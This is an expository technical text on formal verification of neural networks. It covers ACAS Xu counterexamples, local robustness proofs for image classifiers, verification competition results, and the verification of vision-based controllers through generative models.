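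The ten results leave most possible encounters unchecked, and *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reports some that are unsafe. The paper uses rounded states, as Jia and Rinard do, and works backwards in time. Its finding applies to the early prototype networks used in the verification benchmarks, not to the lookup table or later versions of the system.

One encounter in the paper shows what a single-decision property can miss. An intruder approaches from behind on nearly the same heading, and the distance shrinks from about 4,200 to 1,800 feet in eleven seconds. The system advises a weak right turn until the intruder is 2,300 feet away, then a strong right turn. It uses four different networks because the time to loss of vertical separation and the previous advisory both change during the encounter.

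None of the ten properties covers any moment of this encounter. Properties 1 and 2 apply only when the intruder is more than 55,000 feet away, and properties 3 and 4 only when it is straight ahead. The others apply to networks not used in this encounter, except for property 9, which requires an oncoming intruder.

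## What can be proved about networks that take whole images?

ACAS Xu properties can cover a large range of encounters because five numbers describe each one. For image networks, verifiers instead prove local robustness, which means that the network's answer for one image stays the same under any slight change to its pixels. By 2026, verifiers could often prove this for classifiers with a few million parameters, and they could do so on one small set of problems for a network with 138 million.

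### One picture at a time

Nobody tries to verify an image classifier on all possible images, because the search would be far too large and nobody can specify the correct label for every image.

Checking robustness doesn't require a list of correct answers, but no classifier that gives at least two different answers can be robust at every picture. If it answers "dog" for one picture and "cat" for another, and we gradually fade the first into the second, the answer changes somewhere along the way. Near that point, a tiny change to the picture is enough to alter the answer. Researchers therefore pick particular pictures, usually from a test set, and check each one separately.

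The largest change allowed to any input value is the radius ε. If f_j is the network's score for class j and c is the correct class, local robustness requires that every x in the box around the picture satisfies

f_c(x) − f_j(x) > 0 for every other class j.

With 100 classes, a proof has to establish 99 of these inequalities, and an input that violates any one of them is a counterexample. Verifiers bound each difference f_c − f_j directly because separate bounds on the two scores would be looser. Separate bounds could combine the lowest f_c with the highest f_j even if no single image produces both.

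Each picture in the CIFAR collections of small photographs has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values, which makes 3,072 inputs. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a radius of 1/255 allows a change of one brightness step. The resulting box is 2/255 wide in every direction and fills about 10^−6468 of the space of all pictures. It still has 3,072 dimensions and contains 3^3072 different stored pictures (more than 10^1465), because each value can go down a step, stay the same or go up. Running the network on all of them, as Jia and Rinard did with 860,672 grid points for collision avoidance, is infeasible.

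### Results on the competition's image networks

The table shows the results of α,β-CROWN, the overall winner in 2025 and 2026, on five image benchmarks. The 2025 figures come from Kaulen and colleagues and the 2026 figures from Ladner and colleagues. ResNets are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture, with added shortcuts between layers. Vision transformers cut the picture into patches and compute how much weight to give the other patches when processing each one.

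| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Time limit | 2025: proved / false / unsolved | 2026: proved / false / unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two ResNets | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 100 / 29 / 71 | 127 / 33 / 40 |
| TinyImageNet, one ResNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 100 s | 137 / 38 / 25 | 139 / 38 / 23 |
| Two vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 125 / 0 / 75 | 123 / 0 / 77 |
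| VGG16 | 150,528 | 138 million | 20 min on average | 17 / 1 / 0 | 18 / 0 / 0 |
| Traffic signs, three networks | 2,700–12,288 | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 / 43 / 2 | 0 / 36 / 9 |

"False" means the verifier found a counterexample. The two years' results are not directly comparable, because the problems seem to change between years. In an aircraft maintenance benchmark, for example, the tools settled all 62 problems both times, but 39 of the properties were true in 2025 and 45 in 2026.

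The shares were also measured on filtered pictures, not ordinary test pictures. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the designers removed every picture that plain bound propagation could already verify. They kept some pictures with known counterexamples, about 18% of the CIFAR-100 set, to catch verifiers that claim false proofs. For the transformers, they removed the easy proofs and every picture for which a strong attack found a counterexample. The attack followed the network's gradient for 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points.

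SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in 2026, shows how much this filtering matters. It tries a standard attack and then bound propagation, with no splitting. On CIFAR-100 it found 33 counterexamples, as many as α,β-CROWN, but proved nothing. On a malware classifier with about 4,000 inputs, it proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN proved. Running without a graphics processor may explain part of its failure on CIFAR-100. But the malware problems have more inputs than the CIFAR problems, so input dimension alone does not determine whether a property needs a search.

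The Challenging Certified Training benchmark allows a comparison of one verifier's results on filtered and unfiltered problems from the same networks. Its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each of six image networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture, and the verifier settled 95% of the 60,000 problems. The designer then picked 60 problems, including 18 that had timed out and 18 that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. In the 2026 competition, with an average limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, or 63%.

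### When nobody can check the answer

Some of the highest shares come from answers that the scoring could not properly test. In 2025, the strict scoring credited NNV with 190 proofs on the 200 CIFAR-100 problems and α,β-CROWN with 29 counterexamples. If those counterexamples are valid, at most 171 of the properties can hold. When Kaulen and colleagues allowed a small tolerance for rounding, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong and 171 remained. NNV had therefore claimed a proof for every property without a known counterexample. In 2026 it claimed 93 proofs.

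A similar question arose in 2026 on the transformer benchmark, where a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties and α,β-CROWN reported 123. But ACT settled only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems and lost points for ten answers on two other benchmarks. Its transformer proofs may all be right, but a false one could easily have gone unnoticed because the designers had removed nearly all the pictures with counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues caution that this benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

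The transformers are also hard to verify, even though they are small. They have about 50 times fewer parameters than the ResNets, with only two or three layers and three attention heads, and they classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The difficulty comes from attention, which multiplies values that both depend on the input and passes the results through an exponential function. Neuron splitting can make the bound of a ReLU network exact, but in a transformer it only narrows the ranges in which these curved functions operate, so the bound gets closer to the true value without becoming exact.

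### How the size of the change affects the work

The small network from the earlier sections shows what happens as the radius grows. At the point x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0, both neurons output 0.5 and y = 1. The property to prove is that y ≤ 1.9 for every input within ε of this point. Both weighted sums lie between 0.5 − 2ε and 0.5 + 2ε, so both neurons stay active for all these inputs as long as ε is below 0.25. Up to that radius, the triangle relaxation's upper bound on y is exact. Beyond it, the relaxation gives 0.75 + 3ε, while the true maximum is 1 + 2ε.

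| Radius ε | Range of both weighted sums | Largest output | Bound from the relaxation | Result for y ≤ 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 | proved at once |
| 0.3 | −0.1 to 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.65 | proved at once |
| 0.4 | −0.3 to 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.95 | needs splitting |
| 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.25 | false |

The verifier has to split only for radii between about 0.38 and 0.45. Below that range, one bound is enough to prove the property, and above it, running the network once on a counterexample shows that the property is false. The verifier therefore does the most work just below the radius at which the property becomes false, where the margin is small and the relaxation error is large.

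In an image network, a larger radius also makes more neurons unstable. Suppose a first layer has 1,000 neurons, every weight has size 0.05, and the weighted sums for the unchanged picture are spread evenly between −5 and 5. On a CIFAR picture, a radius of 1/255 moves each sum by up to 3,072 × 0.05/255, or about 0.6, so about 120 neurons have sums close enough to zero to be unstable. At 2/255 there are about 240, and at 8/255 about 960. The upper limit on the size of the search tree, 2^u for u unstable neurons, rises from 2^120 at the smallest of these radii to 2^960 at the largest, for this layer alone.

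Reluplex's robustness times on ACAS Xu, described earlier, fit this pattern. They rose steeply with the radius around one input where the network's advice never changed, so no counterexample could end the search early.

Training can reverse the pattern when each network is made for a particular radius. The six networks behind the Challenging Certified Training benchmark come from certified training, which includes computed bounds in the training objective so that proofs become easier later. Ladner and colleagues report these results for all 10,000 test pictures per network:

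| Pictures and radius | Network | Classified correctly | Proved robust | Timed out at 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

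Verification times out far less often on the CIFAR-10 networks for a radius of 8/255 than on those for 2/255, although the input boxes are four times as wide in every dimension. This is probably because training for a large radius pushes more neurons into a fixed state, which simplifies the network. The networks for the larger radius are also less accurate, at about 57% compared with 84%.

At 2/255, the wider network classifies more pictures correctly than the standard one, but α,β-CROWN proves fewer of them robust. The wide network could still be the more robust of the two, because adding the timeouts to the proofs gives an upper limit on robust accuracy of 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the standard one. The benchmark's designer argues that verification time has therefore become a major obstacle to progress, since a more robust network is of little practical value if nobody can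 complete the proofs.

The "proved robust" column gives the percentage of sampled test pictures that have a proof. Each proof covers only the box around one test picture. The percentage can be used to estimate how often a new picture of the same kind would have a proof, just as test accuracy can be used to estimate how often the network will be right.

### Traffic signs: one job, thousands of inputs

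A network with a narrow job can still be hard to verify if it has many inputs. ACAS Xu chooses among five pieces of advice, and the traffic sign networks in the competition choose among 43 signs. But the sign networks take images of 30 × 30, 48 × 48 or 64 × 64 pixels, which means 2,700, 6,912 or 12,288 inputs. A network in the aircraft maintenance benchmark predicts a single number, the remaining life of a component, from 400 to 800 inputs of sensor data.

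The input dimension depends on how the situation is represented to the network. Radar and transponders can reduce an encounter between aircraft to a handful of numbers before it reaches ACAS Xu. One could also describe a traffic sign by its shape, colours and symbol, but another program would have to extract these from the picture, and that program would need checking too.

The competition's tools solved a high share of the traffic sign problems, but only by finding counterexamples. The benchmark uses three pictures for each of three networks and five radii (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 on the brightness scale from 0 to 255), which makes 45 problems, nine for each radius. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 and proved none. Since only two problems remained open, the property was false in at least seven of the nine problems with the smallest radius. In those cases, a change of a single brightness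 step was enough to break it. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, and again no tool proved any property.

The networks may misclassify a few of these images even without any perturbation, in which case the property fails at every radius. This probably explains only a small part of the result, because the three networks classify between 82% and 96% of the German test signs correctly.

These networks are binarised: most of their weights and hidden values can only be −1 or 1, which saves memory and energy in a car. Each hidden unit outputs the sign of its weighted sum, which makes the effect of loose bounds much worse than with ReLUs. If a weighted sum lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the triangle relaxation of a ReLU is at most 0.05 too high, but a sign unit can output −1 or 1, so the verifier has to allow for a jump of 2. Attacks are also harder, because the sign function is flat on both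 sides of its jump and gives them no gradient to follow. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, the runner-up found 22 and PyRAT found one.

Even a successful proof would cover only a small neighbourhood of one photograph. The network for 64 × 64 images correctly classifies 96% of German signs but only 88% of Belgian and 82% of Chinese ones, on the sign types that the datasets share. Images of signs from different countries differ by much more than the few brightness steps that a proof would cover.

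### The largest networks

The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGG16, which classifies photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the VGG16 properties on a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding agent, proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. In 2025, nnenum settled 15 of the 18 problems without a graphics processor.

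All 18 are local robustness properties, some allowing changes to a single pixel and others to the whole image. In VGG16's first layer, which has 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels and about 3.2 million neurons, changing one input value affects at most 9 positions per filter, or 576 neurons. The affected area widens with every layer, but the early layers, which hold most of the neurons, stay almost entirely fixed.

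Properties that let every input value change are much harder. VGG16 has about 13.6 million ReLU neurons, so even if only one in a thousand were unstable, 13,600 would be. No search could cover a large part of the possible combinations of their states in 20 minutes. The proofs succeed because the margin is wide enough for the bounds to prove the property after few splits, or none. They show that a complete verifier can handle a network of this size when the property is easy enough. The 18 chosen problems are too few to estimate how often that happens for ordinary photographs.

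Verifiers can also prove other kinds of property about image networks. One benchmark uses a simplified object detector that takes 52 × 52 colour pictures and proposes five boxes for each cell of a 13 × 13 grid. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved for 66 of 72 pictures that at least one box still identifies the object after any allowed change. Another benchmark, MetaRoom, derives its pixel ranges from the movement of a robot's camera. Its networks have up to 7.4 million parameters and 5,376 inputs, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties and found counterexamples to six. The camera movements are tiny, such as a shift of 0.01 millimetres or a turn of 0.00025 degrees.

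The largest input in the competition has 1.2 million values and belongs to an aerospace benchmark whose network has 1.8 million parameters. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT settled all six of its problems in both years, always by finding a counterexample. The other benchmarks with networks of more than 60 million parameters let only two or five inputs vary.

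## Can a large network be verified through a few input variables?

A large network can be verified through a few input variables if those variables determine its whole input. A second network can generate an image from the variables, and a verifier can then treat the two networks as one network with few inputs. In the 2025 competition, three tools settled all 21 problems about networks joined in this way. The largest of these networks had 68 million parameters. The proofs cover only the images that the second network can generate.

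### Joining two networks

A generator is a network that produces an image from a few numbers. If its output feeds an image network, the pixels become an internal layer of the combined network, and a verifier that uses input splitting only has to split the ranges of the generator's few inputs.

The small network from the earlier sections can illustrate this if we treat x1 and x2 as two pixels. Put a generator in front of it with one input t, between 0 and 1:

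x1 = −t, x2 = t.

As t rises, the first pixel darkens and the second brightens by the same amount. The property to verify is y ≤ 0.5. In the joined network, the weighted sums are x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = −2t. Neither is ever positive, so y is always 0. A verifier that writes every value as a formula in t proves the property with one bound. Plain interval arithmetic treats the pixels as independent and gives only y ≤ 1, but halving the range of t lowers the bound to 0.5 on each half, which proves the property.

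If we drop the generator and give the verifier only the range of each pixel, with x1 between −1 and 0 and x2 between 0 and 1, the input region becomes a box with two free inputs instead of one. The box includes images that no value of t produces. One of them is (0, 1), where y = 1, so the property is false on the box.

### Keeping an aircraft on the runway

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) applied this construction to a network used to steer a taxiing aircraft, in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. (This is Sydney Katz; Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.) A camera on the right wing photographs the runway, and the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line, p, and its heading error, θ, from each picture. A fixed formula then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

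The network takes 8 × 16 pixel greyscale images, so it has 128 inputs, far too many for input splitting. The starting box is also unclear, because nobody can list every combination of pixel values that looks like a runway. Earlier work had found sequences of pixel noise that drove the aircraft off the runway, but such a search cannot prove safety, and pixel noise does not resemble skid marks or a change in the light.

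The researchers built and checked a joined network as follows:

1. They used a flight simulator to take 10,000 pictures along a 200-metre stretch of one runway, with the aircraft up to 11 metres from the centre line and up to 30 degrees off course.
2. They trained a generator on these pictures as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network learns to tell generated pictures from real ones and the generator learns to fool it. The generator's inputs are p, θ and two latent variables. These are random numbers meant to capture whatever the position and heading leave out, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible.
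3. Most verification tools needed plain ReLU networks, so they trained a simpler generator, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to imitate the original.
4. They connected this generator to the controller, which gave a network with four inputs.
5. They divided the possible values of p and θ into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles that any state in the cell and any allowed latent values could produce. It used input splitting with zonotope bounds.
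6. From each range of angles and the equations of motion, they worked out every cell that the aircraft could enter next.

The verifier marks every cell off the runway as unsafe, then marks every cell that might lead to an unsafe one, and repeats this until there are no new cells to mark. The latent values can differ at every time step, so the result holds even if the image varies from one moment to the next.

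If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error, it stays on the runway. The method could not determine whether it stays on the runway when it starts in cells near the edge, pointing away from the centre line, probably because the aircraft has no room left to turn. The researchers also proved that an aircraft starting on the runway within 10 degrees of the right heading reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

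Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) note in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that the original pictures were 200 × 360 pixels in colour. That is 216,000 values, compared with the 128 that the controller receives. They list this reduction and the simpler generator among the simplifications that made verification feasible. The four-input method therefore succeeded on a small controller, which does not show how it would work on a large one.

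### Large networks with few free inputs

The competition includes much larger joined networks. One benchmark uses generators that produce images of the view from a car with another vehicle ahead, at 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels. Each generator has five inputs: the distance to the vehicle and four noise values that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The property allows the five inputs to vary within small ranges and requires the estimate to stay in a slightly wider range around the distance given to the generator.

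Another benchmark uses the taxiing network. Its properties require the network's output to stay close to a simple linear formula on each part of the input space, so that engineers can analyse the formula instead of the network.

The table compares these benchmarks with others from the competition. It shows the α,β-CROWN results reported by Kaulen and colleagues, and average time limits calculated from the 2026 totals of Ladner and colleagues.

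| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Settled in 2025 | Average time limit in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 2 min |
| Taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 | 15 min |
| Generated car images | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 | 17 min |
| TLL networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 10 min |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 20 min |
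| MetaRoom | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 | 3.5 min |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 | 100 s |

The largest car-image network has about 5,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network but the same number of free inputs, and verifiers settled every car-image problem. The CIFAR-100 networks are much smaller, but about a third of their problems remained open. This comparison is rough, because the CIFAR-100 designers removed the easy pictures and the car-image properties cover small ranges. Twelve of the 21 car-image properties were also false, so verifiers proved nine.

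With so few inputs, even sampling is effective. The sampling tool SobolBox gave the right answer on 19 of the 21 car-image problems and all 60 taxiing problems, although its results do not prove that a property holds.

Benchmark tables can overstate the number of free inputs. In one benchmark, a generator shears an image of a handwritten digit and passes the result to a digit classifier. The competition reports list 792 inputs, 784 pixels plus eight others. Each property fixes the original image, so at most eight inputs vary. In 2025, three tools settled all 72 of the benchmark's problems.

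The VGG16 properties that change a single pixel need no generator, because the verifier fixes all other inputs. But a proof for one randomly chosen pixel does not cover a change to its neighbour. The figure of 18 out of 18 also includes properties that let every pixel change, so it does not measure the single-pixel case on its own.

In MetaRoom, a robot's camera shifts or turns slightly, so only one physical variable changes. The benchmark gives the verifier a box bounded by the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement. The real images form a curve inside this box, but the verifier has to cover all 5,376 dimensions, as in local robustness. A proof for the box also holds for every real image, because the box contains them all. However, a counterexample may be an image that no camera position produces, like the point (0, 1) in the small example.

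Verifiers could still solve most MetaRoom problems, probably because the movements are so small. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each solved 99 of 100. PyRAT returned an answer for all 100, but counterexamples contradicted two of its proofs when the organisers allowed a small tolerance for rounding.

### Why size still matters

Each bound takes longer to compute in a larger network. One pass through the largest car-image network takes at least thousands of times as many multiplications as one through an ACAS Xu network. Every extra layer can also add relaxation error. In the earlier estimate of (rC/δ)^d boxes, the generator keeps the exponent d small, but its layers increase C, the looseness of the bound. A looser bound adds fewer boxes when there are few free inputs, since doubling C multiplies the estimate by 2^5 for five inputs but by 2^3072 for a CIFAR image.

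Results from nnenum, which lists activation patterns, show that a network with few inputs can still be hard to verify. It solved every ACAS Xu problem, but on the two-input TLL networks it found all 17 counterexamples and proved only one of the 15 true properties. The five other tools that entered, apart from NNV, settled all 32 problems, although SobolBox's 15 claims that a property holds were again not proofs. The TLL networks are randomly generated and have many zero weights, so verifying them takes less work than their parameter counts suggest.

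A braking system illustrates the computation needed. A network estimates the distance to a stationary obstacle from a camera image, and a controller decides 20 times per second how hard to brake. The state consists of the distance (up to 60 metres) and the speed (up to 30 metres per second). The verifier divides these ranges into 10,000 cells and must show for each cell that the car stops in time, which can involve 238 consecutive decisions.

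Cai, Fan and Bak replaced the camera with a generator of 430,000 parameters that draws greyscale images, and their method left 38% of the cells unresolved. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett resolved every cell with the same generator in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026). They proved 6,536 cells safe and found collisions from the other 3,464. Many of those collisions were unavoidable. Even at full braking, the car slows by 7.93 metres per second every second, so no controller could stop it in time in about 31% of the cells.

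This took 1,043 hours on an H100 GPU, almost all of it on the cells that the earlier method had left open, at about 16 minutes per cell. By comparison, α,β-CROWN settled every ACAS Xu problem in the 2025 competition within the 116-second limit, and some in about 8 seconds, including start-up time. Network size accounts for only part of the gap, because an ACAS Xu property concerns a single decision.

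Akinwande and colleagues isolated the effect of network size better in another experiment. They kept the generator and the two state variables the same, changed only the network that estimates distance from the image, and gave each version about 10 hours of processor time.

| Network that reads the distance | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Time per proved cell | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
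| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 5 min | 0.38 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 11 min | 0.38 m |
| Attention, large | 1.73 million | 10 | 58 min | 0.17 m |

The larger attention network had 15 times as many parameters as the smaller one and needed about five times as much computation per proved cell. The type of layer also mattered, since an attention network took twice as long to verify as a convolutional network of nearly the same size. The slowest network to verify was also the most accurate, so choosing a network that is easy to verify can mean accepting larger errors.

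Memory can also be a limit. For colour images, Cai, Fan and Bak had used a generator with 3.86 million parameters. The resulting verification problem did not fit on the H100, even though the state still had only two variables.

### Which images do the proofs cover?

A proof about a joined network holds for every image that the generator can produce within the allowed ranges. If the real camera produces a different image, the proof does not apply.

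A poor generator can even make verification easier, because a network that produces fewer images leaves the verifier fewer cases to cover. Katz, Corso and colleagues trained their simpler generator in two ways. The version trained by competing against the GAN's second network produced almost only images taken between the centre-line dashes, so a proof using it would have covered few images in which a dash is visible. For verification they used the other version, which was trained to copy the original generator and did not have this fault.

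Recall measures how well the generator covers the training pictures. For each training picture, a verification method finds the closest picture the generator can draw for the same position and heading. Recall is the share of training pictures for which this distance is below a chosen limit. The version of the generator used for verification came closer to the training pictures than the faulty one. Its worst match, at a position near the limit of the training range, showed the line at the runway's edge at a slightly wrong angle.

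The controller's estimates had similar errors on simulator images and generated images, and simulated taxi runs from nine starting positions looked alike with both.

This evidence is limited because the recall figures use the pictures that trained the generator, all of which come from one simulated stretch of runway. The researchers left other weather and times of day for later work. They also narrowed the latent ranges from ±1 to ±0.8, removing 36% of the latent values, after the first verification results showed that the generator often produced flawed pictures near the limits. They report that this barely affected recall, but a recall score cannot rule out that some real picture lies far from everything the generator produces.

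Akinwande and colleagues object to GANs because the noise inputs have no physical meaning. An engineer cannot tell which lighting or weather a proof for all latent values between −0.8 and 0.8 covers. The researchers' alternative model takes physical quantities such as lighting as inputs, so a range of inputs corresponds to a range of conditions. They train it on simulated images with known values of these quantities.

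They compared the models on images left out of training, using a structural similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. On the braking task, their model had far fewer parameters than the GANs but scored 0.71 in greyscale and 0.82 in colour, against the GANs' 0.45 and 0.49. On the taxiing task, their smallest model scored 0.867, only slightly above the simplified GAN's 0.849. Part of the advantage may come from training their model to maximise this same score, which GANs are not trained to do.

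A high average score does not prove coverage either. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee connecting their model to the camera it replaces, and that they have tested it only on simulated images.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) proposes a less demanding test. The camera affects the system only through the controller, so a generated image can differ from the real one as long as the controller responds to both in nearly the same way. If a controller ignores the sky, for example, errors in the sky don't matter. This test is closer to what safety requires, but its result holds for only one controller, so the test has to be repeated after retraining. The match also has to be checked on a sample of real images, and it may not hold for images outside that sample.

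The method in that paper produces exactly one image for each state. Akinwande and colleagues criticise models of this kind for leaving out variation between images taken in the same state, such as changes in lighting, so the verifier does not cover that variation.

Verifiers could allow for small errors by proving the property for every image within a small distance of a generated one. Katz, Corso and colleagues suggest combining generated variation with pixel noise as future work. This would add 128 free inputs to the existing four for their controller, and 3,072 for the colour braking system. The verifier would then have to handle as many free inputs as in a local robustness problem, although the allowed noise could be small if the generator is good.
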